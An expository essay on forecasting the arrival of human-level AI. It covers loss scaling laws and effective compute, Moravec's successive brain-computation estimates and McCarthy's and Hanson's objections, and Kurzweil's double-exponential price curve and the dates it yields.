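# Dating human-level AI from loss curves and from brain-equivalent hardware

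## How a trend becomes a date

Since the 1970s, some researchers have tried to predict when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive by extrapolating measurable trends. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then projected when a computer of a given price would match it, a point called hardware parity. Some newer forecasts instead start from language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing to train it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has extended that curve to estimate how much computing human-level work would require.

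The two kinds of forecast measure different things, but both combine a trend, a threshold and a bridge assumption. The trend is a quantity with a record of steady growth. The threshold is the value of that quantity at which the forecaster says human-level AI arrives. (Some forecasters predict transformative AI instead, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The bridge assumption is that reaching the threshold brings general capability. Moravec and Kurzweil assume that fast enough hardware will lead to a machine that thinks as well as a person. Epoch AI assumes that an AI whose text an expert cannot tell from a human's is as competent as the human who would have written it.

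### The date formula

Suppose the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year. After T years it stands at its present level times that factor raised to the power T. Setting this equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives the date:

T = log(threshold / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post looking back at a well-known 2020 forecast, calls this step "simple division", which is accurate once both quantities are in logarithms.

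A hypothetical quantity stands at 1 today, quadruples every year, and has to reach one million. The base-10 logarithm of a million is 6 and that of 4 is about 0.6, so the wait is about ten years. Raising the threshold tenfold would add less than two years, while halving the growth rate, so that the quantity takes two years to quadruple, would double the wait to about 20 years.

| Threshold | Yearly growth | Years to reach it |
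|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4× | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 4× | 11.6 |
| 1 million | 2× | 19.9 |
| 10 million | 2× | 23.3 |

A tenfold mistake about the threshold adds less than two years at the faster rate. Halving the speed of growth doubles the whole wait.

A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about the brain's computing power and still fairly sure about the decade in which human-level AI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021) presents the argument as an imagined conversation with Moravec. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec allows that his brain estimate might be off by a factor of a thousand, but replies that this is only ten years of Moore's law, the long-running, regular doubling of what computer chips can do.

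How far a mistake in the threshold moves the date depends on how fast the trend grows, though. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 1.4 years at the first rate and by almost six at the second.

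Errors in the growth rate can shift the date more. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson projected that the useful computing behind the largest training runs would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the actual figure at 10.7-fold and the total increase needed at about twelve factors of ten. By the formula, that increase takes 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 at the faster one. Recalculating Davidson's model with the newer growth figures moved its date from 2043 to 2030.

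### Running a system and training one

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP measures a total amount of arithmetic, like distance, and FLOP/s measures how much a machine does each second, like speed.

Confusing FLOP/s, a rate of computation, with FLOP, a total amount, produces absurd comparisons. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One machine running at Carlsmith's speed would take about 500 billion seconds, or 16,000 years, to do that much computation. It would be a mistake to read the 500 billion as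 a number of brains.

The computing speed needed to run a system also differs from the total computation needed to create it. Training means running the system repeatedly on examples and adjusting it after each batch. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played about five million games against itself in training.

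For language models, the ratio follows from a simple count. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they consist of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token. Training on that token takes about 6N FLOP, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, or 3D times as much as processing one token. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, the ratio is about three trillion.

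A machine with hardware parity could run a human-level program if somebody had one, but the comparison doesn't show how to get one. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised this and offered further arguments about software. He also explains that forecasts based on training computing handle this problem better, because training turns computing and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". A threshold that includes training therefore gives at least a rough estimate of the computing needed to produce the software. But the estimate is right only if the forecaster knows what performance a given amount of training will produce. Carlsmith calls that question centrally important and doesn't assume an answer to it.

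### Loss and effective compute

For language models, a narrower version of Carlsmith's question has a measured answer. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is ln(1/0.25), or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 would give zero. The model's loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) is the average of these values over many tokens, so lower is better.

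A loss scaling law is an equation that gives loss as a function of model size, amount of data or training compute. Researchers train many models of different sizes, fit the equation to the losses they measure, and use it to predict the loss of a model larger than any they have trained.

Developers also learn to reach the same loss with less compute. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms since a base year. If a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and methods have become ten times as efficient since the base year, the run counts as 10^27 effective FLOP.

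The timelines model that Epoch AI published in 2023 calculates effective FLOP by multiplying the dollars available for a training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and by the algorithmic gain. Growth in spending slows as spending nears a capped share of world output, and growth in algorithmic gains slows as they near a ceiling. The model relies on the bridge assumption when it counts transformative AI as having arrived once effective FLOP exceed the requirement. The program runs the calculation many times with different draws for the uncertain inputs, and the probability for a given year is the share of runs that have passed the requirement by then.

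The algorithmic gain is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates, from Meta's first Llama models, that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about fivefold a year, with a 95 percent interval from twofold to tenfold. Multiplying that interval by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute gives growth in effective compute of 10 to 50 times a year. A threshold a million times above today's level would then be six years away at the slowest rate and about three and a half at the fastest.

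That estimate also assumes, for lack of data to check, that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They trained small models of two designs: the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the standard. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017's training runs gives a gap of about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for big runs are projections. Still, "effective FLOP" is a less reliable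 unit than FLOP, because part of any growth rate in effective compute depends on the scale and baseline the forecaster chose.

### Two views of what loss adds

On one view, fitted scaling laws give forecasters evidence that Moravec and Kurzweil lacked. Both had good records of how fast computers improved, but they had no measured relation between the computing a system used and how well it performed, which scaling laws provide. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, present their approach as an "empirically grounded" way to bound the computing that human-level performance requires. Matthew Barnett develops the case in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). He argues that forecasting automation requires a way to get from training compute to performance, and that there are signs loss provides it. The researcher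 David Owen found that, for most of the tasks he examined, the loss predicted by scaling laws could adequately account for models' scores. Barnett concedes that nobody has such data for the great majority of tasks in the economy. For those he relies instead on a theoretical argument that a system must be competent if experts cannot distinguish its output from a competent person's.

The opposing view is that old and new forecasts share the same untested step. Yudkowsky's argument against the 2020 report predates the loss-based forecasts but also applies to them. He says the date of human-level AI depends on the supply of computing, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the supply of computing has a graph. He thinks it doesn't help to switch from the computing needed to run a brain to the computing needed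 to create one, because the eventual builders will use computing in a way that resembles neither. He compares the method to reasoning from energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind the 2020 report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the estimate works as a soft upper bound. If one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable by some year, somebody will probably have built it by then, by that route or a cheaper one. Barnett and Besiroglu also claim only a bound. A bound is easier to defend than an exact estimate because the true requirement may be far below the threshold, but it still assumes that reaching the threshold would be enough. Yudkowsky counters that the expensive route might not work at any price,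 and that Moravec never knew that people could "put in X amount of compute and get out Y result".

A scaling law partly addresses that complaint, because a forecaster can use the fitted curve to predict the loss that a given amount of computing will produce. The remaining dispute is over how loss translates into the ability to do a scientist's or an engineer's work.

### What would count as a test

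Correctly predicting the input to a forecast is only weak evidence that the forecast's date for human-level AI is right. Yudkowsky himself credits Moravec with projecting the speed of supercomputers to within about two years, but that accuracy only supports the hardware projection. Similarly, a developer who correctly predicts a large model's loss before training it has tested the scaling law, but not the assumption that a particular loss corresponds to human-level AI.

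To test the link between compute or loss and capability, a forecaster has to write down, before a system exists, which tasks it will manage, how reliably, and at what level of compute or loss. Yudkowsky points out that anyone looking back can search through a thousand trends and find one on which everything happened on schedule. Owen's result is some evidence that loss and task scores move together, but it accounts for scores that were already known.

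Comparing forecasts of a future model's performance on new tasks would also help test the two views. If loss carries information about capability, someone who knows the model's loss should forecast better than someone who knows only the year and the size of the computer. If the second forecaster does just as well, the fitted curve makes predictions about text more precise but doesn't improve the estimate of the date.

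Arrival dates are poor tests of a forecasting method because there is only one arrival, and a wide enough range can include it by luck. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is still unclear whether the 2020 report's averaged thresholds look reasonable because the method was sound or because its errors cancelled. Claims about the next few years are easier to check, and critics can make them too. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that models built like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the previous year, would stop improving not far above its level however much computing power they were given. This guess tested the trend because it was about where the loss curve would flatten. It has fared badly, since the scaling laws have mostly held.

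## Moravec's estimates of brain-equivalent computing, 1976–1999

In the 1970s Hans Moravec was at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle navigate by television camera. The computer took several minutes to process each picture, and he came to think that AI lacked computing power more than ideas. He estimated the brain's computing power several times over the next 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he explains why his estimates kept changing.

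| Version | Brain estimate | Method | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10^12 operations per second | Count of switching operations in the brain | A million linked microprocessors, after ten years and a few billion dollars |
| 1976 essay | About a million times an AI laboratory's computer | Visual system; state changes of neurons | $1 million of processors, about 1986 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 |
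| 1998 paper | 10^14 instructions per second | Retina, scaled up by volume | Home computers before 2030 |

### The millionfold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec compared AI to early flight. Birds proved that flight was possible, but inventors failed while their engines were too weak, and they learned aerodynamics only once they had bad aeroplanes to experiment with. He thought faster computers would let researchers try out crude programs and improve them in the same way.

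To find out how much computing power was missing, Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, starting with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he assumed that the visual part of the brain was a thousand layers deep, with each layer applying one simple operation to a million-point picture. At ten pictures a second, the layers would perform 10,000 whole-picture operations every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec then cut the figure to about 100,000, because a computer doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

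His other comparison used information theory. He treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change state once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10's rate on the same measure was about 8.5 million bits per second. The ratio is nearly five million, which Moravec rounded to "about a million".

Moravec expected falling prices to close the gap in a decade. The price of an electronic component had been falling tenfold every five years, but he predicted a hundredfold fall over the next five, as microprocessors reached the mass market, and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that. In 1976, $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. After a thousandfold fall in prices, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million of them. At the historical rate, that fall would have taken 15 years.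 His forecast was five years shorter because it assumed an acceleration that hadn't happened yet.

In the mid-1980s AI researchers were still working at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), roughly the speed of a PDP-10. The main change was in Moravec's view of who would pay. He recalls that he first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for funding like that of nuclear weapons laboratories, which might produce a big enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he thought even that unlikely and began to forecast when cheap machines would be fast enough instead. This moved the forecast much further than any revision of the brain estimate did. A $1,000 computer has to be ten thousand times as cost-effective as a $10 million one of the same speed. If cost-effectiveness grows tenfold every five years, that takes 20 years,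 which is about the gap between the two dates in *Mind Children*.

### The retina calculation

For the book Moravec dropped his earlier methods and started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and it does something that robotics programmers had already written software for, which is to find edges and motion in an image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the later version of the sum:

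- 1 million detections × 100 instructions each = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the size of the brain relative to the retina) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

The million detections correspond to the million fibres of the optic nerve, each carrying the result for one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed a hundred instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina seems to process roughly ten images a second.

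Moravec based all of those numbers on observations, but the factor of 100,000 assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. The factor is also loose. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a piece of tissue that thick and a full centimetre square would fit into the brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres 30,000 times. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article for *Scientific American*, he counted only the retina's 0.02 grams of image-processing circuitry and made the brain 75,000 times heavier than that. He rounded to 100 million MIPS both times.

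The result also depends on excellent software. A computer at the threshold of 10^14 instructions per second could run only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a brain neuron by neuron, because a single neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each cell.

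Moravec found some support for his estimate of 100 million MIPS in the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the usual ratio in computers. But computers have that ratio because it suits their buyers, and he had no separate reason to expect it in a brain.

### Neuron count or volume

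Moravec estimated the retina's computation at 1,000 MIPS in both 1988 and 1998. The tenfold rise in his estimate for the whole brain came entirely from how he scaled up from the retina. In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons, and in 1998 by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Anders Sandberg questioned the change in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and his readers. Sandberg put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina at 10^8, a ratio of between 1,000 and 10,000. He concluded that 100 million MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too small, but his ratio implies that it would be too large, since it gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain. The top of that range matches the 1988 estimate. The counts in Moravec's 1998 paper (100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the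 retina) give a ratio of only 1,000, which puts the brain at 10^12 instructions per second, or 1 million MIPS.

Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones with the same tissue and energy, so he expected it to maximise computing per unit of volume. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He admitted that the retina could be a misleading guide to the rest of the brain, in either direction. It has to be thin and transparent, which may have forced evolution to pack its circuits unusually tightly, or may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

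Sandberg also made his own estimate. He multiplied about 10^14 links between columns of cortical neurons by 100 spikes a second and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec objected that counting switching events is a poor way to measure computation, since what matters is the end result and "not the fuss in doing it". He had counted such events himself in the early 1970s and again in 1976.

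These methods give estimates of the brain's computing power from 10^12 to 10^16 operations per second, and the choice between neurons and volume alone accounts for a factor of up to a hundred. This spread made little difference to the predicted date. Moravec raised his threshold tenfold in 1998 and still expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. The doubling time for computer power had fallen from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s.

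### McCarthy's objection

The more serious disagreement was about whether enough computing would produce intelligence at all. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, replied to the 1976 essay within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power".

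Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that computers were just too slow to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to test it. If the visual system applies a thousand operations to a picture, and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds for each operation, then the PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture as fully as a brain does. The newer KL-10 model would need about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, he should be able to demonstrate it slowly on the machine he had.

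Slow computers can help to explain why nobody had found a program that could see, even though a slow computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a fast one can. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec writes that he often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, before he could tell whether a change to his program had helped. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so he couldn't reasonably try them.

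Moravec's bridge assumption was that a brain's worth of computing is enough to run a human-level program, and that researchers with that much computing would find the program by trial and error. McCarthy aimed his comments mainly at the second part.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By the 1990s Moravec also had an answer to sceptics who might point out that AI had made little progress since 1960 despite much more powerful computers. He argued that AI researchers had never had the use of that extra power. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS.

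Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes AI laboratories using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so the machines got no more powerful. Once a 1-MIPS computer cost $1,000, laboratories had no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the computing power available to AI programs began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years computers learned to read print and recognise speech, and robot vehicles that had struggled to cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country.

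If this history is right, 30 years of slow progress are very weak evidence against Moravec's view, because nobody had tested it. The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, Hanson wrote, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the best machine anyone had, Moravec needed to show what that machine was, and some AI groups had owned much faster computers before 1990.

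In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. In his simple model of Hanson's proposal, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would achieve human-level AI in year 20, when their machines reached 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have enough power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could get through the necessary trial and error. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vast amounts of computing, and claimed only that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

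That claim is too weak to support the dates. Computing power can limit the pace of AI research while it is scarce and stop doing so before anyone reaches human-level AI. Another reader, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, noted that the Fifth Generation project had promised machines with very high rates of logical inference and that little had come of it. Moravec replied that nobody would expect human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's. By his estimate, AI researchers had been working with computing power equivalent to only a hundred-millionth of a human brain.

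### Vision and chess as evidence

To show that capability follows computing power, Moravec listed what computer vision had achieved, or seemed about to achieve, at each speed.

| Speed | Task in real time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot | Thirty years of simple vision programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow roads | Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
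| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the surroundings roughly in three dimensions | Stereo vision programs, including Moravec's |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find solid objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

Nobody had run the last task at the speed shown. Moravec took programs that needed about an hour at 10 MIPS and correctly calculated that a machine a thousand times faster would finish in a few seconds. The hour-long runs were the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for. But researchers had therefore found the method while working at 10 MIPS, and needed the extra power only to run it faster.

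The list shows that faster machines could do visibly harder things over a ten-thousandfold increase in speed. Unlike a loss scaling law, it can't be fitted with an equation or used to work out how much a tenfold increase in speed improves performance, because each row has a different task and no score. The speeds are also approximate. *Rise of the Robots* reports that Navlab V steered itself for more than 95 percent of a trip across the United States in 1995 using a 25-MIPS laptop, a quarter of the power in the table. The speed in the last row is one ten-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

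Moravec could come closer to plotting a curve for chess, because chess players have numerical ratings. The best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Over the same period, the number of move sequences a machine could explore increased ten-million-fold. Each tenfold increase would have been worth about 270 rating points if search speed had accounted for the whole rise, but Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endgames, and better scoring of positions. His chart plots ratings against the year, so it doesn't separate the effects of these improvements from that of search speed. A result from 1977 comes closer to isolating the effect of hardware. A program from Northwestern University, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those previously used for chess, won the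 Minnesota Open against a field of strong players.

Chess is also useful because chess programs kept improving during the long stall, when most of AI stayed at 1 MIPS. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Moravec took the improvement as a sign of what other fields would do with similar hardware. Hanson thought selection was a more likely explanation. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought progress there depended on computer speed, and had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knows. There was no particular reason to expect ability on those problems to keep pace with hardware. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both enormous computing and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He thereby conceded part of Hanson's point, since he had extrapolated only the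 supply of computing.

### Did Kasparov use a thirtieth of a brain?

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position. It was therefore doing the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to a game as strange as chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why the machine played about as well as he did.

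Moravec calculated the 1/30, rather than measuring it, by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his own estimate of the brain's. Other estimates would have given answers that sounded just as reasonable: about 1/3 with his own 1988 estimate, and about 1/300 with Carlsmith's later figure of 10^15.

Moravec's other figures imply that the brain's efficiency varies widely between tasks. He rated human arithmetic at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, which for a brain of 100 million MIPS is an efficiency below one part in 10^14. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, judged average computers to be about equal to people at chess and theorem proving but a million times less capable at perception and movement. By that comparison, an ordinary person's brain has an efficiency of about one millionth at chess. This is compatible with 1/30 for Kasparov, since Moravec added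 that hardly anyone else could reach that level. But with efficiencies that vary so widely, a chess result is not enough to distinguish an estimate of 10^13 from one of 10^15.

The match doesn't even give a firm minimum for the brain's computing power. Deep Blue needed three million MIPS because its method was to examine as many positions as possible, looking an average of fourteen half-moves ahead. A program that chose its moves more cleverly could have matched Kasparov with less.

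### Dates for hardware and dates for capability

Readers have often confused Moravec's dates for computers with his dates for intelligent machines. The best-known case is the opening of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in which Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec says that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The claim has since spread as fact, including in a summary of the essay on a wiki page titled *Hans Moravec*.

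The passage in *Mind Children* is about hardware. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach his brain estimate of 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. He headed the section "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028 and so fits the personal computer forecast. He allowed longer for machines that think like people. The book's first sentence, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1988, is "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years."

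Moravec tied progress in AI to the machines that ordinary researchers could afford, for which the date in *Mind Children* was 2030. There is still an argument for judging him by his 2010 date for supercomputers: if computing is what AI lacks, the first supercomputer with enough of it should suffice, whatever it costs. But Moravec didn't expect anyone to use a supercomputer that way. In 1998 he asked why anybody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", and by his own recollection he had already given up on an AI supercomputer before he wrote *Mind Children*.

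The 1998 paper also contains a reason why cheap hardware might matter for training. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on large central computers, perhaps with a thousand times the power of a robot's own computer, and then copy the finished programs into every robot they sold. A robot brain costing $1,000 would fit this plan well, because by then a $10 million computer should be about ten thousand times as powerful. But he didn't estimate how much training a human-level program would take, so none of his dates depends on such an estimate.

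His dates for capability varied more than his dates for hardware. In 1991 he expected robots that reason to appear between 2030 and 2040, and robots that could replace people in every essential task after 2050. His earliest date in these years came in a 1998 reply to readers, where he wrote in passing of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". *Rise of the Robots* predicts a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and robots that surpass people well before 2050. Its hardware forecast is more cautious than his own data imply. Moravec says computers must improve a millionfold, which he expects to take 30 or 40 years at the then-current pace. A millionfold improvement is 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the yearly doubling he reports for the 1990s. His 30 or 40 years match the slower rates of the 1980s and before.

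Moravec imagined reaching the thinking robot through a series of products. A robot with the mind of a lizard would need 5,000 MIPS and might arrive by 2010. One that learns like a mouse would need 100,000 MIPS, one that rehearses actions in its head like a monkey would need 5 million, and one that reasons like a person would need 100 million. He expected sales of each generation to pay for the next. This was how he thought the software would get developed, and it depended on a robot industry that did not yet exist.

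Moravec also described what would prove him wrong. He wrote that if more computing power doesn't lead to human-level abilities, people will eventually find particular animal or human skills that robots still can't perform even when their computers are powerful enough to match the whole brain.

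## Kurzweil's computing trend and his date of 2029

Ray Kurzweil also forecast when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, but he started from a different estimate of what the brain does. Moravec had scaled up from the retina. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, counted the connections between neurons instead:

- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 100 trillion connections
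- 100 trillion connections × 200 calculations per second = 2×10^16 calculations per second

The calculation treats every connection as a small processor that is always running. Its result is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. Moravec's objection to Sandberg also applies here, because the calculation counts events in the brain without estimating how many of them a good program would have to reproduce.

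### From 2×10^16 to a trillion

Nine years later, Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) used the same product and called it "conservatively high", but he drew a later date from it. In 1992 he had expected a personal computer with specialised neural circuits to match the brain in 2012. He had started from a chip that was 150 million times too slow and assumed that such chips would quadruple in power every 18 months. In 2001 he used the price of computers in general, which was falling more slowly, and got 2023.

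By 2005 he had a new method. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, began with computer programs that reproduce what one part of the brain does, and scaled each of them up to the whole:

- Moravec's retina calculation gives 10^14 calculations per second.
- The researcher Lloyd Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain comes to about 10^14.
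- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, needed 10^8. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for the brain.

Kurzweil used a higher figure than these results, 10^16, to be cautious. He thought the agreement among the results supported the approach, but they all depend on his assumption that the parts of the brain that plan and reason do about as much computing per neuron or per gram as the three regions studied, which handle sensation or movement.

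The book still uses the figure of a hundred trillion connections, each able to act every five milliseconds, which gives about 10^16 events per second. Kurzweil now allowed a thousand calculations per event instead of one, and reached 10^19 calculations per second. He thought a computer would need that many to copy a particular person's mind, but that 10^16 was enough to match human abilities. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, argued that Kurzweil's estimate was out of date and far too low, because neuroscientists had found that the brain's connections process information themselves. Dettmers estimated that this adds several orders of magnitude to the computation required.

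Kurzweil's later figures are less clear. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he returned to 2×10^16 but attributed it to simulations of brain regions, which had given him 10^14 to 10^15 in 2005. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of his latest book, he has since lowered the estimate to 10^14.

In Science Friday's radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said that matching people would take "about a trillion calculations per second". That is 10^12, a hundredth of the figure the reviewer reports. But he had just been describing a chart of calculations per second per dollar. If he meant a trillion per dollar, a $1,000 computer would do 10^15 calculations per second.

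### The fitted price curve

For the other half of the forecast, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic chart steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed for a given price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2000. He therefore fitted a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The equation is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*:

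calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. In 1900 the 3.4 has a power of zero, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11, or −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours or so. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, which is 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023 the steps are:

- 3.4^1.23 = 4.505
- 6.00 × 4.505 = 27.03
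- 27.03 − 11.00 = 16.03

The curve therefore reaches 10^16, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, in about 2023. The same equation gives a date for each of his other estimates.

| Brain estimate | Where Kurzweil used it | When the curve reaches it for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2024 interview, if he meant a whole machine | 2009.8 |
| 10^14 | 2024 book, according to a reviewer | 2016.6 |
| 10^15 | 2024 interview, if he meant each dollar | 2019.8 |
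| 10^16 | 2005 book, to match human abilities | 2022.9 |
| 2×10^16 | 1992, 2001 and 2008 | 2023.8 |
| 10^19 | 2005 book, to copy a particular mind | 2031.5 |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten million and the dates by 22 years. Kurzweil likewise calculated that if his brain estimate was a thousand times too low, the delay would be about eight years, and if it was a million times too low, about fifteen. The second factor of a thousand adds less delay than the first because growth keeps speeding up.

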